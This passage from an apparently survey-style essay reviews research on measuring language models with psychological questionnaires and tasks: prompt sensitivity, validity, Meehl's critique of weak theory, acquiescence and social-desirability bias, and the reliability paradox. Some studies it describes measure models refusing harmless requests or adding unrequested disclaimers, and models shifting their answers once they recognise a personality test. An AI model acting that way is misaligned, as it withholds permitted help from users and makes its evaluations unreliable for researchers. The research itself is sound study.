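Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 forms of the prompt on several models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was more consistent, especially in preferring to save more lives and to save people over pets, but only 12.61 percent of its answers were the same in all 16 forms. That standard is demanding, because if each of the 15 alternative forms independently changed just 13 percent of the answers, only about 12 percent would stay the same throughout.

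More capable models were still sensitive to how researchers asked the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits to a post, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, because the models changed 4 to 13 percent of their verdicts when they judged the same post again.

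Changes to the procedure had larger effects. On a sample of unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets out how the model should behave, changed 22.5 percent. When the researchers gave the models the post without any instructions and classified the replies afterwards, the share of verdicts that blamed the post's writer fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Part of that drop may come from the classification, since two human readers sorting such replies into five categories agreed only 66 percent of the time. The task is also different, because a model not asked for a verdict can offer sympathy or advice instead. Four models built to reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent, and 19.4 percent of their verdicts changed overall.

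All these models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But a researcher who tests a new model with only one prompt cannot tell whether its answers are more stable.

### What model researchers report

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, drew seven requirements from the professional standards for human testing:

- The test gives reliable scores for the model.
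- Evidence supports the intended interpretation of those scores.
- The format suits the model, so that a text-only model gets a written test.
- The model has not seen the test material in training.
- In a comparison of several models, the test is valid for each of them.
- Any translation of the test has evidence of its own.
- The researchers document the procedure well enough for others to repeat it.

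Löhn and colleagues applied these seven requirements to 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023, which used 34 tests. No study met all seven, even though they accepted any supporting evidence, however weak. Of the ten studies that compared several models, only one thoroughly checked that its test was valid for each model. Nine studies changed the test items to avoid contamination, but only one of these showed that the new items still worked like the old ones. It compared a model's answers to the original and reworded items of an anxiety questionnaire and found similar scores.

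Only two studies fully met the requirement for a repeatable procedure. Many of the others had published their settings or code but fell short because they used a commercial model that its owner could withdraw at any time, so the low count overstates how secretive the researchers were.

Language model benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, also have this problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks' developers defined what they were trying to measure for 78.2 percent of them, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They offered some evidence of construct validity for 53.4 percent. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so for most benchmarks a reader can't easily tell whether one model's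 lead over another is due to chance.

Also, 38.2 percent of developers had taken material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. They recommend that developers test secondary skills like this separately, check for contamination, analyse errors and explain why the tasks represent the ability in question.

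There is little sign yet that practice has improved. The two reviews cover work up to 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 van Nuenen and Sachdeva still described results from a single prompt format as common. Researchers do now have more detailed guidance in Lin's (2026) *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, which sets out six stages, from deciding what kind of claim a study will make to limiting the conclusions to what it tested. The workflow requires researchers to validate the test on models before the main experiment. They should also publish the exact prompts, raw outputs, code, model version, settings and dates. Much of this answers, for software, Flake and Fried's questions about versions, scoring and modifications.

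Good reporting made Takemoto's error easier to find, in the sense that Oh and Demberg could inspect his code, but fuller reporting wouldn't have prevented it.

### Trying every combination

A defender of machine psychology could reply that these choices matter less for models than for people. People get bored and remember their earlier answers, but a researcher can restart a model as often as she likes. She could therefore run all 1,152 versions of a study instead of defending one. With a 50-item questionnaire, that would take 57,600 answers, far fewer than the roughly 800,000 that Oh and Demberg's 16 prompts required for each model.

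Researchers should use this advantage. If one model scored as more agreeable than another in 1,100 of the 1,152 versions, a lucky choice of prompt could not explain the result. If the order flipped in half of them, readers would know not to trust a paper that reported only one version.

However, the 1,152 versions are a sample from an unlimited number of possible wordings, and researchers have to decide which wordings count as the same question. Asking a model whether it is talkative and asking whether it writes long answers might be two versions of one item or two different items, depending on what extraversion means for a model. Repetition also can't correct a fault that every version shares. For example, Oh and Demberg's first replication reproduced Takemoto's results almost exactly because it used the same unbalanced scenarios.

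Repeated runs can also create false confidence. Löhn and colleagues point out that a model's steady answers at temperature zero show only a small part of what it might say. Lin separates three checks that researchers often run together: repeating the same prompt, rewording it, and changing the settings or model version. He also warns against counting repeated answers as independent participants. Ten thousand runs of one model under one prompt can give a very precise average, but they are still evidence about only that model.

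Language models are quick to retest, which also makes selective reporting easier. A psychologist who wants a particular result from people has to recruit a new sample for each attempt, while someone testing a model can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon and publish only the best result. Lin recommends that researchers fix their prompts, analysis and stopping rule in advance, which would let readers distinguish a planned search through the combinations from one that continued until a combination gave the desired result.

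## Weak theory: why a test score says little without an account of what produces it

A research team could choose its prompts and scoring in advance, report everything, and still learn little, because the prediction it tested would probably have come true whether or not the theory behind it was right. Several psychologists think their field's deeper problem is that its theories are often too vague to predict what a score should be or what should follow from it, so hardly any result counts against them.

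### Predictions that can hardly fail

Most psychological theories predict only the direction of a result, such as which of two groups will score higher. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that this is a very easy test to pass, because two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. He and a colleague were analysing 45 variables in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, and 91 percent of the pairs of variables were significantly related. The variables included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. With a large enough sample, a psychologist will nearly always find some difference, and a theory with no merit will predict its direction correctly about half the time.

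In a small study, noise often hides the difference, so a worthless theory usually fails the test. Better data therefore make the test easier to pass, whereas in physics they make it harder, because a theory that predicts a specific value has less room for error as instruments improve. Meehl's problem especially affects studies of language models, since a researcher can repeat a questionnaire until even a trivial difference between two models is statistically significant.

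*Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) uses the weather to show why a theory is more convincing when its successful predictions are specific. Nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that predicted rain at some time in April. If it correctly predicted rain on exactly seven days, people might call it a lucky coincidence. If it also correctly predicted which seven days and how many inches would fall on each, they would start to take it seriously. Psychologists rarely made predictions that specific. Meehl complained that they lost interest in their theories without confirming or refuting them, as they had with "level of aspiration", a concept that was fashionable when he was a student.

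*Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) illustrates the problem with a numerical example about the theory that bodily movements activate related ideas. One team tested an instance of this by having people turn rolls of kitchen paper clockwise, which was supposed to make them more open to experience. The theory doesn't specify which movements will work, so a failed experiment barely counts against it. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50 percent chance of being true, and any particular effect has a 10 percent chance of being real if the theory is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false. After a failed experiment, the reader should still give the theory a 48 percent chance. If the theory instead implied that the effect must occur, and the effect had a 20 percent chance of being real without it, the same failure would lower the theory's chance of being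 true to 20 percent.

"This model has a personality" is a vague theory because we can't tell from it which answers or actions would show that the model lacks one.

In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue that good theories are scarce because they are hard to build. Psychologists have few robust findings that a theory must explain, they have trouble establishing causes, and many of their constructs are of doubtful validity. The validity problem is partly circular because, on Cronbach and Meehl's account, psychologists need a theory to show that a test is valid and valid tests to find out whether the theory is true.

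### Whether measurement can come first

Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, doubt that better practice can break this circle. They accuse psychologists of a "cardinal error", confusing the thing they study with their means of studying it. For example, a questionnaire item that describes a person's belief is not the belief itself. Coding "agree" as 4 also doesn't show that the belief comes in amounts that numbers can represent.

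Arnulf, like Wulff and Mata, reports that the wording of questionnaire items is enough to predict patterns in people's answers. A language model could therefore reproduce those patterns because it has learned what the words mean, whether or not it has the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure.

On a more optimistic view, measurement can improve before theory does. Instrument makers had good thermometers in the eighteenth century, long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Meehl himself listed psychometric assessment among five traditions in clinical psychology that he expected to last. Alfred Binet, who built an early intelligence test, made progress by graphing how answers to each item changed as children developed. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) similarly propose profiling an AI model's dispositions, such as how easily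 users can sway it, without first settling whether it has a mind.

But thermometer makers could check their instruments against melting ice and boiling water. Some properties of models allow a comparable check. For instance, researchers can take the answers for which a model's stated confidence is 90 percent and count how many are right. Nobody has a comparable check for a model's anxiety, so measuring before having a theory is more promising for confidence than for anxiety.

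### Why a human-like average is weak evidence

Sühr and colleagues apply Meehl's argument to a common kind of study, in which researchers give a model a Big Five questionnaire and find that its average scores resemble people's. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages on the five traits are near the midpoint. In one reference sample they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.
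2. A respondent who gives every item the same answer also scores 3, provided that half the items are reverse-keyed.
3. A model can therefore have a human-like average without having the trait.
4. If its average is not human-like, researchers can say that it has a different personality.
5. So neither result puts the claim that the model has a personality at risk.

A model that always ticks 5 scores 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reversed ones, which averages 3. A model that answers at random also averages about 3. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions sometimes give constant answers.

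The argument works against that study design, but it has limits. Constant answers can't produce an average of 3.66, so a prediction about all five averages would be somewhat riskier. Researchers could also say in advance which scores would count against a human-like personality, so that they could not explain away a failure by relabelling it.

Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests specific to it. They want to base these tests on the ways models actually differ, which may not include anxiety or trust. This recommendation depends on their other arguments, that the human constructs and the tests' calibration may not apply to models. The point about averages alone would not rule out a human test that made riskier predictions.

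### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Human theory does supply some predictions that could fail. For example, people who report more self-control tend to take fewer risks. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such links hold in 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. In another, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and honesty. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three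 temperatures.

Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction found in people. That is close to the 50 percent that Meehl expected of a worthless theory. Qwen3 235B, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction, was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o had 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, so the link may be stronger in more capable models. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering, and the 12 models it tested are now old.

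Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Training made the models' self-descriptions more coherent. They became steadier, and self-regulation scores were related to the Big Five mostly as they are in people, but the self-descriptions still did not predict behaviour.

Han and colleagues also used persona prompts meant to make the models more agreeable. The prompts greatly increased the models' self-reported agreeableness but had a small and inconsistent effect on their tendency to give in to the user's opinion.

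One weakness is that the figures for each model come from differences among its own runs, while theories of personality concern differences between people. Those theories give little reason to expect that a model will turn over fewer cards under the prompts where it describes itself as more self-controlled.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models with one another instead. He also replaced the human traits with things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items about these behaviors 30 times. Factor analysis gave five factors, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

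Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the five traits, and three other language models rated all of them. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so they reflected many of the same differences among the tested models. The tested models' self-descriptions correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

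| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative, because the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. The correlation of 0.40 for verbosity is fairly high, given that noise in the ratings capped it at about 0.55, but with only 25 models, its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

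For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have concluded that this scale worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

### What the gap refutes

Meehl pointed out that researchers can't derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also have to assume that their instruments work and that they ran the study as planned. Physicists can usually rely on their instruments, because the physics that explains how a particle accelerator works is largely the physics they use it to study. But a psychologist's theory of anxiety doesn't explain why an anxiety questionnaire should work.

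Han and colleagues' prediction depended on at least four assumptions: that the model has the trait, that the questionnaire measures it, that the task brings it out, and that the trait affects behaviour as it does in people. The prediction failed, so at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

People's self-reports don't predict their behaviour very well either. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel observed that questionnaire scores seldom correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Many psychologists continued to believe in traits and argued that one situation is a noisy sample of someone's behaviour, so researchers should average over many situations. The same argument could apply to a model tested on one card task. It is less convincing against Contreras's result, because he averaged over many replies from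 each model and still found a correlation well below 0.30.

Contreras's study also narrows down the explanation. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the models do seem to differ in guardedness, at least as a pattern of behaviour. Borrowed human constructs can't be the cause, because he wrote the items about models. The most likely cause is the questionnaire. Contreras had also written items that describe a scenario and offer four possible responses, and these ranked the models quite differently from the ordinary items about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two forms of self-report that disagree this much can't both be good guides to behaviour. However, 20 prompts may have been too few to bring out the traits.

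The human constructs may still be at fault. A questionnaire about extraversion could fail when given to a language model both because self-report is a poor method and because extraversion is the wrong thing to ask about.

### What a theory of a model would have to predict

Freiesleben wants researchers to write down a network of expected relations before they build a test. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that treats reasoning as a broad ability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, check that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check whether reasoning relates to other abilities as expected. In his example, reasoning should correlate positively with working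 memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues note that benchmarks may correlate simply because models trained with more computing power do better on all of them. The predicted positive correlation between reasoning and working memory would therefore be unsurprising even if the theory were wrong. The predicted independence from emotional intelligence is a better test, because computing power would tend to produce a correlation there too.

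When results contradict the network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable, but it can also protect a theory from counterevidence indefinitely. Meehl compared this reasoning to "heads I win, tails you lose", because researchers count a success as support for the theory but blame a failure on the measure. They could prevent this by stating in advance how many independently built benchmarks must contradict the network before they revise it.

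Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model only on cautious self-descriptions and another only on examples of refusing ambiguous requests. If he is right, the first copy should describe itself as more cautious without refusing more often, and the second should refuse more often without changing its self-description much. If both measures rose in both copies, that would be evidence against his explanation.

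Researchers could also look for a direction in the model's activations that controls refusals, like the one Vennemeyer and colleagues found for sycophantic agreement. They could then strengthen that direction while giving the model the guardedness questionnaire. If refusals rose and the answers stayed the same, they would have found a cause of guarded behaviour that the questionnaire does not detect.

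## How a habit of answering can look like a trait

Contreras's questionnaire gave coherent scores that were barely related to how the models behaved. That can happen when respondents answer largely out of habit, for example by agreeing with most statements. Psychologists have studied such habits in people for decades and have ways to separate them from traits. Meyer and colleagues applied one of these methods to 56 language models and found that habit explained most of the differences between the models' apparent personalities.

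### Acquiescence, position bias and social desirability

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. One explanation, from *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, is that people automatically accept a statement in order to understand it, and that rejecting it takes a second step, which an unmotivated respondent may skip. The *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes research in which some young people used 4 and 5 on a five-point scale far more often than 1 and 2 regardless of the item, while others had the opposite habit. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place or label, such as the preference for "(B)" that Oh and Demberg found.

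Social desirability is a tendency to claim good qualities and deny bad ones. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) point out in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* that it depends on what the item is about, whereas acquiescence does not. Meyer and colleagues use "response bias" only for habits that do not depend on content, so the term covers acquiescence and position bias but not social desirability.

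Psychologists detect acquiescence, a habit of agreeing, with reverse-keyed items. A worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but an acquiescent person will tend to agree with both. The Big Five Inventory-2 has equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items, so acquiescence largely cancels out of the total, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains. Researchers can similarly balance the positions of the options in a choice task, for example by presenting the riskier lottery as option A in half the problems and as option B in the rest.

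Reverse-keyed items have drawbacks. Van Sonderen and colleagues analysed 700 patients' answers to a fatigue questionnaire with ten items about tiredness and ten about fitness. For pairs of items with nearly the same content, such as "I feel tired" and "I am rested", 2 to 10 percent of the patients gave contradictory answers, depending on the pair. The researchers blame inattention and confusion, and they recommend wording all the items in the same direction. That would get rid of the contradictions, but researchers could no longer tell a tired patient from one who agrees with everything.

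Balancing a questionnaire doesn't remove social desirability, because someone who wants to look calm will deny worrying and also claim to keep cool. Psychologists have instead measured it with statements that few people could honestly affirm, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes from the Marlowe–Crowne scale. But some people who agree may be telling the truth. Perinelli (2026) surveyed 2,648 people six times at yearly intervals and found that their rank order in social desirability stayed much the same, as it would for a personality trait.

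### Separating the trait from the habit

In Sühr and colleagues' equation for a single item, a habit of agreeing would be part of the error term ε. Meyer and colleagues give it a term of its own:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θ is the respondent's trait level, on the same scale as the answers. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans toward agreeing and negative for one who leans toward disagreeing. The last term, ε, is random noise.

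Over many items, the noise largely cancels. A respondent's average answer is then about θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. If F and R are these two averages, then

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale. On a balanced questionnaire, F and R are both 4, so the trait estimate is 3, the midpoint, and the bias estimate is 1. The same model would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward items and 2 on one with only reverse-keyed items, where recoding turns each 4 into a 2. A researcher could therefore make the model look extraverted, introverted or average by choosing the items.

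| Respondent | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| High trait level, no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High trait level and a habit of agreeing | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The same reasoning shows whether trait or bias varies more across a group. Differences in trait move F and R in opposite directions, and differences in bias move them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, and F and R each have a variance equal to the sum of the two. The correlation between F and R, ρ, is the difference divided by the sum. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

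bias share = variance of b / (variance of θ + variance of b) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 would mean that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of +1 that they differ only in bias.

### What the models' answers showed

Meyer and colleagues gave each model the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with roughly balanced keying, and started a new conversation for each item. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people. Among people, the forward–reverse correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. Among models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent.

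Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 without those models. Misread negations don't explain the result either. Models often make mistakes with words like "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negations hardly changed the correlations.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. They averaged 0.23 on the researchers' index of bias across the personality and risk tests, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human profile. Averaging many people cancels their individual biases, so the human figure is a strict standard. The proprietary models were about as biased as the median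 person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

The bias shares apply to differences between models, not to how much of any one model's profile comes from habit. If every company trained its models to describe themselves as equally agreeable, the trait would hardly vary, and even small biases would account for most of the variation. Some profiles clearly come from more than a habit of agreeing. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness on the Big Five Inventory, and people averaged 3.55. The inventory includes reverse-keyed items, so a model that agreed with everything could not score 4.69.

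Some models also leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, which is why Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users explains the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded from questions about legal texts that five models lean toward answering "no" in English, even when "no" means agreement. However, his counts show the opposite for four of the five. A consistent respondent would answer "yes" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of the answers should be "yes". Four of the models answered "yes" 60 to 65 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49 percent of the time. The four may have a habit of saying yes, or they may have trouble with the word "disagree".

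### Why a high alpha can mislead

A habit of agreeing can raise Cronbach's alpha by making answers to different items correlate. Suppose ten items measure only a habit of agreeing, and the raw answers to every pair correlate at 0.60 across models. If all ten are forward items, alpha is 0.94, which looks excellent. If five are reverse-keyed, recoding them makes the correlation negative for the 25 pairs that combine a forward and a reverse-keyed item, and leaves it positive for the other 20. The average correlation is then about −0.07, and alpha falls below zero.

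Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern across 29 instruments (the five Big Five scales and 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking). In the models' answers, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation among items. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments the models' answers showed almost no consistency, and on one task alpha was −0.52. People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but the relation was much weaker (−0.41), and their answers remained fairly consistent on balanced instruments.

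The 29 instruments also differ in topic and format, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that keying is the cause. But the correlation held in all ten ways the researchers questioned the models, including showing the earlier items and reversing the order of the answers.

One-sided scales can't distinguish a trait from a habit of agreeing in people or in models, so this weakness is inherited. The size of the bias in models, however, is a transfer failure. On the personality questionnaire, trait differences among people outweigh differences in bias by at least five to one, so a one-sided scale would still mostly rank people by the trait. Among models, differences in bias outweigh trait differences by at least four to one, so the same scale would mostly rank them by their habit of answering.

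### Default models and models with a persona

Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state, at temperature zero, and treated each model as one respondent, which is open to debate. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models in general. The tests covered only personality and risk. Bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on the index) than on the personality instruments (0.30), so it may well differ again for moral values or depression.

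Results differ when models are given personas. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models played the part of real Lithuanian employees and answered workplace questionnaires, using details such as each person's job role and education. Answers to forward and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models checked. On average, the models' acquiescence was only 0.24 human standard deviations higher than the employees'.

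The two results are compatible because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared personas played by the same model. The personas differ in trait, but the model's habit of answering probably stays much the same across them. By the formula above, this gives a negative correlation even if models differ greatly in bias.

Alpha was still higher than in the human data in 79 percent of comparisons. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model takes a general outlook from the persona and applies it to every item, including items about things people treat as distinct. Alpha can therefore be too high even when acquiescence is low.

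### Why social desirability counts as trait

A model that favours socially desirable answers might answer 4 instead of 3 to "I sympathise with others' feelings" and 2 instead of 3 to "I insult people". Its trait estimate for agreeableness would then rise from 3 to 4 and its bias estimate would stay at zero, as if it had become more agreeable. Meyer and colleagues' method therefore counts differences in how strongly models favour desirable answers as differences in trait. Even the 10 to 19 percent of variation that they attribute to traits may partly reflect this preference.

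In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found large shifts of this kind. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Between single items and batches of ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for Llama 2.

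The researchers think the models recognise that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the type of test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test also shifted its answers to single items about as much as asking five items at once did.

Salecha and colleagues checked whether acquiescence could explain the shift by rewriting the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed. A growing habit of agreeing would then have made GPT-4 look less agreeable and less conscientious. Its scores still moved in the desirable direction, though by only 0.37 points. Acquiescence probably doesn't explain why the shift was smaller, either. The standard questionnaire, which mixes forward and reverse-keyed items, produced about the same shift as a version with only forward-keyed items, whereas acquiescence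 should have made the standard questionnaire's shift smaller. The negations in the rewritten items may have reduced the shift.

A model's answers to single items may also be a poor baseline. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used a similar design with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. But their single-item answers about anxiety and depression were near the middle of the scale, so part of the shift could come from a habit of choosing a middle option when there is little context. The same habit could have affected Salecha and colleagues' study, where GPT-4's single-item averages ranged from 2.87 to 3.64. The alcohol results don't fit this explanation, because some models' single-item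 answers were close to the bottom of the scale.

Meyer and colleagues got their main result by presenting one item per conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least socially desirable answers. The trait share might be larger if each conversation included the whole questionnaire, but some of the increase could come from social desirability.

Models differ in how much they prefer socially desirable answers, even when given one item at a time. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires this way and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in the models' summary scores. Models at one end agreed more with statements about inner experience, and those at the other end agreed more with socially desirable statements. Item content explained only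 about 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items were related to this dimension, so answering habits that don't depend on content may also contribute.

One remedy is to make respondents choose between statements that sound equally good, such as one about being organised and one about being kind. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 personas, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to make a good impression. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction with ordinary rating scales, but only four did with matched pairs. The pairs measured the personas' assigned traits somewhat less accurately, although they also collected half as many answers. The experiment shows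 how far a model's answers can move when it is told to make a good impression, which may be further than they move by default.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words for qualities such as morality and emotional arousal instead of answering questionnaires. They separated the judgements all models share from each model's tendency to rate high or low. A further 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variation, depending on the quality, came from differences in how individual models rated particular words. Models therefore differ in more than their habits of answering, but researchers have yet to show that these differences predict anything else the models do.

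## Why an effect that everyone shows is poor at telling individuals, or models, apart

Hagendorff and colleagues trusted experiments more than questionnaires. Researchers who give models laboratory tasks often also compare the models by the size of the effect each one shows. Psychologists have found that comparing people this way is hard to justify, even for some of psychology's most dependable effects.

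The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and a person's Stroop effect is how much slower they are on average. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) mentions a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments and found the Stroop effect every time. An effect this dependable can still be a poor measure of who is more distractible.

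### Two meanings of "reliable"

To an experimenter, an effect is reliable if it appears in nearly every study. To a psychologist who compares individuals, a measure is reliable if it ranks them in much the same order each time. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone, such as practice, this second kind of reliability is

reliability = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance)

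Between-person variance is the variation in people's true effects, and error variance is the variation that chance adds to their measured effects. An experimenter wants a large standardised effect, which is the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the measured effects. Between-person variance increases that standard deviation, so it lowers the standardised effect but raises reliability.

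Here are two invented tasks with the same average effect and the same error:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| SD of people's true effects | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| SD of error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Standardised effect | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of ranking two random people correctly | 65% | 85% |

For Task A, reliability is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.20. The last row assumes that true effects and errors are normally distributed. Task A is better for showing that the effect exists, and Task B is better for comparing people.

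Hedge and colleagues argue that psychologists have in effect selected for tasks on which people show similar effects, because those tasks give clear results in experiments. A task can both produce a clear experimental result and distinguish individuals if its average effect is large enough, but researchers have to check that it does.

### Seven robust tasks, three weeks apart

Hedge and colleagues tested three samples of 50, 62 and 42 undergraduates, each in two sessions about three weeks apart. The first two samples did four tasks: the Stroop task, the flanker task (report the direction of an arrow and ignore the symbols around it), a go/no-go task (press a key for most letters but not for one) and a stop-signal task (cancel a response when a tone sounds). The third sample did three tasks on attention and number. The Stroop and flanker tasks each had 720 trials per session.

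| Measure | Retest reliability |
|---|---|
| Stroop, slowing | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker, slowing | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Go/no-go, mistaken presses | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Stop-signal, time needed to cancel | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Faster responses at a cued location | 0.70 |
| Faster left-hand responses to small numbers and right-hand responses to large ones | 0.22 |
| Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters that form it | 0 |

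The highest reliability for any effect was 0.82, for errors in identifying the small letters, and it fell to 0.74 without one unusual participant. The same students filled in an impulsivity questionnaire, whose five scales had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91. So the low reliabilities of the effects don't simply mean that the students are too similar to tell apart.

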